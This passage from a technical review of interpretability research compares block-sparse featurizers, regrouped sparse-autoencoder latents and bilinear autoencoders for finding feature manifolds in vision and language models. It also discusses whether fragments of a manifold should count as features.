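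Fel and colleagues derive the selection rule from a statistical model in which each feature is independently present or absent, and a present feature's value is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball inside a b-dimensional subspace. Real manifolds are thinner than a ball. A circle, for example, is only the edge of a disc, but a block would represent points in the middle of the disc just as well as points on the circle. The block therefore finds the subspace that contains a manifold, and the researchers have to find the curve inside it afterwards, usually with PCA.

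### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues tested blocks mainly on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose the best size. The researchers instead estimated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, counting the choice of active blocks, their activations, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to specify which ones are active. Choosing 32 of 4,096 blocks takes about 266 bits, compared with about 805 for choosing 96 of 12,288 single latents.

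The descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. Blocks of 16 directions had an average stable rank of only about three. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it can be well below the embedding dimension.

The known curve detector neurons in Inception-v1 and Gorton's latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block of 16 directions responds to all of them. As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution moves around three circles at once, going once around the first, twice around the second and three times around the third. The circles account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the contribution's variance, respectively. Together they span six dimensions, but the stable rank is about 3.4 if the first circle's variance is split evenly between its two directions.

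Fel and colleagues describe the many separate curve latents as an artefact of sparse autoencoders rather than a property of the network. The block shows that a dictionary doesn't have to divide the curve this way, but the network's own curve neurons divide it too.

The researchers also rendered twelve 3D objects with the sun in different positions. One DINOv3 block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. This is good evidence that the blocks represent lighting, but weaker evidence that representing lighting requires a block, because the brightness shows up in the block's norm, a single number that one ordinary latent might also have tracked.

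In the image generator SDXL, they moved activations within a block for pretzels and got images of different kinds of pretzels, judging the results by eye. They suspect that blocks would not suit language directly, so it is unclear how well the results on vision models apply to variables such as years and character counts.

### Manifolds that still split

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared blocks to regrouped latents on synthetic data. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four active in each sample, as in Fel and colleagues' later benchmark. Their featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each, and the autoencoder had the same number of parameters. The scores are the average R² between each feature's true contribution and its reconstruction.

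| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Single latents score low partly because one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. The regrouped latents are a fairer comparison, and they come reasonably close to the blocks when features occur independently. They do worse when features tend to occur together, which is expected because the regrouping methods rely on firing patterns. The Ising method may have the same weakness, since an Ising coupling, like partial correlation, measures the association between two latents after accounting for the others.

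Features can still split across blocks. In ten training runs with different seeds, a feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an R² of 0.8. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so a single block can capture any of them. Splitting persisted with 128 or 512 blocks, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four. This resembles the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in ordinary autoencoders with large budgets, and it is a concern for real models because no one knows the right budget for them.

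Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training to see how two blocks come to represent nearly perpendicular axes of one feature. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature at about the same time and grew more alike for a while, then moved apart. By the end, each captured variation that the other missed, so neither was redundant and training kept both. The researchers don't fully understand why this happens, since the limit of four active blocks should discourage using two for one feature.

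### Tournament Top-K

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the selection rule so that overlapping blocks compete:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Skip a block if its overlap with an already accepted block is above 0.1, and count a win for the accepted one. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop after accepting k blocks.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently.

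The competition starts after about 16 passes through the data, to give the blocks time to specialise. After that, two blocks that share a feature can't fire together. Each fires alone on some samples and has to reconstruct the whole feature, which makes the two more alike until their overlap passes 0.5 and one takes over. Blocks for different features don't become more alike this way, so neither permanently excludes the other.

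Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the data in which features tend to occur together. (This 0.77 is a different measure from the average R² of 0.77 in the table.) Jerpelea and Ananthram report this result only for synthetic data, where the features lie in random subspaces that seldom overlap much. A real model may store related features in overlapping subspaces, and the rule could then prevent blocks for two distinct features from firing together.

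Splitting also occurs in real models. When the researchers trained blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model of images and captions, most features were divided among several blocks. They had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They give few details of these experiments, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that one block usually captures one concept.

### The cost of a fixed block size

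A manifold that is too large for one block has to be split across several. Haiku's character-count curve spans about six dimensions, so it would need at least two blocks of three directions. Blocks of six could hold the curve, but each could also hold up to six unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw such merging on a smaller scale, where one block of three directions held three line segments. Merging partly defeats the purpose of a dictionary, because a block's norm no longer shows which of its features is present.

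Four attempts to mix blocks of different sizes all failed. With ordinary selection, the three-dimensional blocks tended to have the largest norms and took over the line segments. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. A penalty on larger blocks and a JumpReLU version also failed.

The mixture would have had a lower loss if each feature had ended up in a block of the right size. Jerpelea and Ananthram think training can't reach this arrangement because a feature settles into a block early, and moving it would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. If so, better selection rules may help more than better block sizes.

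### Bilinear autoencoders and other designs

Bilinear autoencoders change the latent itself. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used latents that multiply two projections of the activation,

z = (l · x)(r · x)

where l and r are learned directions. The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates of x instead of x itself. Researchers can work out from the weights alone which subspace a latent or group of latents responds to, without running any text through the model. In one such subspace, the first digits of years form a circle that isn't centred on zero.

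In a later version, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, allowed each latent to add up several squared projections, and let training decide which directions to combine. For the weekday circle, one latent could compute

(u · x)² + (v · x)² = r²

which is the same for every day. A single latent can therefore detect the whole circle, but its activation doesn't show which day it is. Researchers can read off the day by projecting the activation onto u and v. The decoder has only r² to work with, and the best reconstruction it can make from that leaves half of the squared error. Training therefore still has a reason to add latents that distinguish parts of the circle.

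In a small Qwen 3.5 model, these combined latents gave a lower reconstruction error than latents with one squared projection each. Five dimensions described most of the combined latents well at the layer examined. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15–50% of individual latents, but on over 90% of the overall subspace when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave to future work whether ablating the latents changes the model's output.

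Fel and colleagues also tested two other designs from 2026 on their synthetic benchmark. One, a mixture of factor analysers, assigns each activation to one of many regions, and averages over regions when the assignment is uncertain. It scored an R² of only 0.38, because an activation that contains both a weekday and a topic is the sum of two contributions, which this design treats as alternatives. Adding the regions' contributions instead raised the score to 0.88. The other design, SMixAE, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when negative activations were allowed and blocks were selected by norm. Both still scored below the block-sparse featurizers.

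Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which documented Haiku's character-count latents, used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating the causes of misaligned behaviour and monitoring models' internal activations.

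## Should a fragment count as a feature?

Regrouping latents only makes sense if the fragments of a manifold belong together, and researchers disagree about what the proper unit is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that interpretability researchers call features, including single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Defining a feature as a property that the network represents doesn't settle whether a fragment counts, because being 45 to 65 characters into a line is also a property, and a researcher can read it off Haiku's activations.

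### Four positions

Engels et al. and Bhalla et al. treat the manifold as the feature and its fragments as products of the sparse autoencoder. Their best evidence comes from interventions. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the weekday circle changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about that day. Engels et al. also moved the activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. A network that reads the circle as a single quantity would give this result, but so would seven separate day detectors if each responded in proportion to the activation's component along its own direction, because the angle alone would determine which one responded most.

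Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give a more formal argument in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say a feature splits at budget k if a dictionary that uses at most k directions at a time needs more than k in total to approximate every point on the feature. With a budget of one, approximating a unit circle takes 16 directions for an error of at most 0.1 and 158 for an error of at most 0.01, even if activations can be negative. With a budget of two, two directions are enough for any accuracy. The number of pieces the same circle splits into therefore depends on the budget and error the researcher chooses.

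However, their own method still spreads the months across many units. In Mistral 7B, 77 ordinary latents and 8 learned subspaces responded to month names.

Gurnee and colleagues think both descriptions are true but differ in simplicity. They describe Haiku's character count as ten latents, a six-dimensional subspace, a curve and a set of 150 probes. The latents were best for getting oriented, the subspace for interventions, the curve for understanding how the model builds and uses the count, and the probes for analysing attention heads. Treating both descriptions as true works here because the ten latents reconstruct the curve well. It is less convincing for Llama's diluted manifolds, where no small group of latents reconstructs the manifold well.

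A more pragmatic position is that the right unit depends on the task. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They found that latents don't meet this standard, so they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends presenting latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. Leask and colleagues don't claim that no canonical units exist, and their evidence concerns dictionaries, so it leaves open whether manifolds are canonical.

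Finally, some researchers have argued in informal discussions that splitting too much is a smaller problem than splitting too little. If a dictionary cuts one feature into several pieces, researchers can still trace a circuit through the pieces, whereas a latent that mixes unrelated features is harder to use. The line-break circuit supports this position, since Gurnee and colleagues first traced it through fragments. The main objection is that latents used for pieces can't represent rarer features, and tracing can't recover a feature that the dictionary has missed.

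### What the definitions imply

Olah's note for Anthropic offers weak support for counting fragments as features. Each point on a manifold defines a ray, which he describes as essentially a one-dimensional feature locked on to one value. A count latent's decoder direction is roughly such a ray. But he says these rays "aren't privileged", and that counting them as features would make the number of potential features infinite. He leaves open whether some manifolds have a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes them especially naturally. Haiku's ten latents are a good candidate because dictionaries of different sizes divide the manifold in the same way. This shows that the division is natural for dictionaries, but it may not be natural for Haiku itself.

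Engels and colleagues define a feature more broadly than their position suggests, as any function from a subset of inputs to a list of numbers. A latent's activation therefore qualifies, and it is trivially irreducible because a single number can't be split into two parts. A separate hypothesis excludes fragments, namely that the model's activations are sums of irreducible features whose subspaces are almost perpendicular. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so they fail this condition, but the plane that contains the circle can still meet it.

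For real data, Engels and colleagues replace the strict test with measures of degree. One of them, the ε-mixture index, is high if the data come from features that don't occur together. In two dimensions, it is the largest share of points close to any one line, where "close" means within ε times the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. With ε = 0.1, an evenly covered circle scores about 0.22, and seven exact points on it, like idealised weekdays with nothing between them, score 0.29. Two equally common features that never occur together score at least 0.5, so by this measure even the idealised weekdays are closer to a circle than to separate features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective and that their definitions are purely statistical, with no reference to interventions.

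Years are a harder case because the answer depends on how Llama stores them. If every year of a century is equally common, the final digit and the decade are statistically independent. If Llama stored them in two perpendicular subspaces, the year would be reducible to two features, and if each decade also had its own direction, a latent for the 1980s would match a whole feature. But if Llama stores the year on circles of period 10 and period 100, an exact position on the larger circle determines the position on the smaller one, so the year is a single feature and the decade latent is a fragment. If noise makes the larger circle accurate only to within five years, a position on it gives little information about the final digit, and the two circles are again almost independent.

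### Two latents and four criteria

Definitions alone therefore don't decide whether a fragment counts as a feature, but four practical criteria can help: whether the latent is stable across dictionaries, has its own causal role, shortens the description of the network, and matches something later layers use. The table applies these criteria to Haiku's latent for character counts of about 45–65 and to a Llama latent for the 1980s.

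| Criterion | Character-count latent | Decade latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | similar range at different dictionary sizes | similar kinds of latent in most autoencoders, but no comparison of their edges |
| Causal role of its own | no direct test | no direct test, but some support from Haiku |
| Shorter description | no, the curve is shorter | shorter than one latent per year, but perhaps longer than two circles |
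| Use by later layers | evidence favours the whole curve | unknown, but plausible |

The count latent does best on stability, but this is weaker support than it seems, because dictionaries trained with similar objectives on the same curve could all divide that curve in the same arbitrary places.

The causal criterion depends on how researchers compare latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing whether a latent is necessary, sufficient and specific. The count latent might well prove necessary, but so might any other short stretch of the curve. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by comparing how the output changes when each latent is removed on the same input. Two latents that never fire together always score zero, because at least one of the removals changes nothing. Latents for the start and end of a line would therefore appear causally unrelated, even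 though both represent the character count.

The best evidence for the decade latent is indirect. Replacing a digit latent in Haiku changed the last digit of a predicted year but not its decade, which suggests that a model can represent the two separately. But the experiment used a different model and didn't test a decade latent.

We can estimate the length of a description by counting the numbers it needs. If activations have d dimensions, ten decoder directions take 10d numbers. Describing the curve instead takes six directions for its subspace and six coordinates for each of the 150 counts, or 6d + 900 numbers. This is shorter whenever d is above 225, and even GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. But it saves at most 40%, so most of the complexity tax must come from interactions between latents, not the latents themselves. For calendar years, two circles need four directions, while ten digit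 latents and ten decade latents need twenty, though the decade latents are easy to label.

The decade is also useful to later layers, because writing "the 1980s" doesn't require the exact year. Singling out characters 45 to 65 has no similar use, and Haiku's boundary heads act on the whole count curve.

The criteria therefore favour different latents. Someone who values stability most would count the character-count latent as a feature and reserve judgement on the decade latent, while someone who cares most about use by later layers would probably do the opposite. This also explains some of the disagreement between the positions, because the case for manifolds depends mainly on what the network uses, and the case for tolerating splits depends on whether a circuit can still be traced.

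### Ten latents, one variable

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which ten tile the character count and 990 each match a different discrete feature. A researcher who counts latents will report 1,000 features. Michaud and colleagues instead count the features that have at least one latent, which gives 991. The difference is small here, but if half the latents were in such groups of ten, the dictionary would represent only 550 features.

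The researcher sets the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents doesn't measure how many features the model has. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that nothing limits how similar the latents can be, so a dictionary can contain latents that are individually interpretable but not clearly distinct from one another.

Estimates of how many features remain to be found have the same problem. Olah argued in 2024 that a dictionary of 13 million features captured only a small fraction of the total. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion. If the average feature took up ten latents, the dictionary would contain only 1.3 million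 features, and multiplying by a hundred would give 130 million.

The factor of a hundred could be wrong too. It is based on the assumption that each place needs its own feature, but a model could represent many places as points on one manifold of locations. To represent a street intersection, the model might need only the two streets and a position. Such a manifold couldn't represent everything the model knows about a coffee shop, such as its name, so some features would still be missing.

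Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, note that most evaluations score latents or pairs of latents separately and average the scores with equal weight. In the example dictionary, the ten count latents make up 1% of such an average. But if 20 latents fire equally strongly on each token of wrapped text, and two of them are count latents, those two supply 10% of the activation. Zhang and Wang found a similar imbalance in real dictionaries, where the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. They therefore weight latents by their share of the activation. The latents with the largest shares are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Some of them could be position latents, whose labels tend to leave out position, but the paper doesn't test this.

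Even with weighting, each fragment still has its own score, which depends on the concept the researcher tests it against. Suppose a count latent fires on a fifth of the tokens in wrapped text and nowhere else. It gives no false alarms as a detector of wrapped text, but it misses 80% of cases, so its F1 score is 0.33. The same latent could score close to 1 as a detector of positions from 45 to 65.

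Zhang and Wang's ideal is a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The ten latents meet this ideal if each range of character counts is its own concept, but not if character count is a single concept. Their redundancy test wouldn't settle which is right, because it checks for latents with nearly identical decoder directions, and ten fragments along a twisting curve can point in quite different directions. A benchmark could instead measure how accurately the ten activations together predict the count. That would require text in which the value of a continuous variable is known for every token, which is easy to produce for line position but much harder for something like the formality of a sentence.
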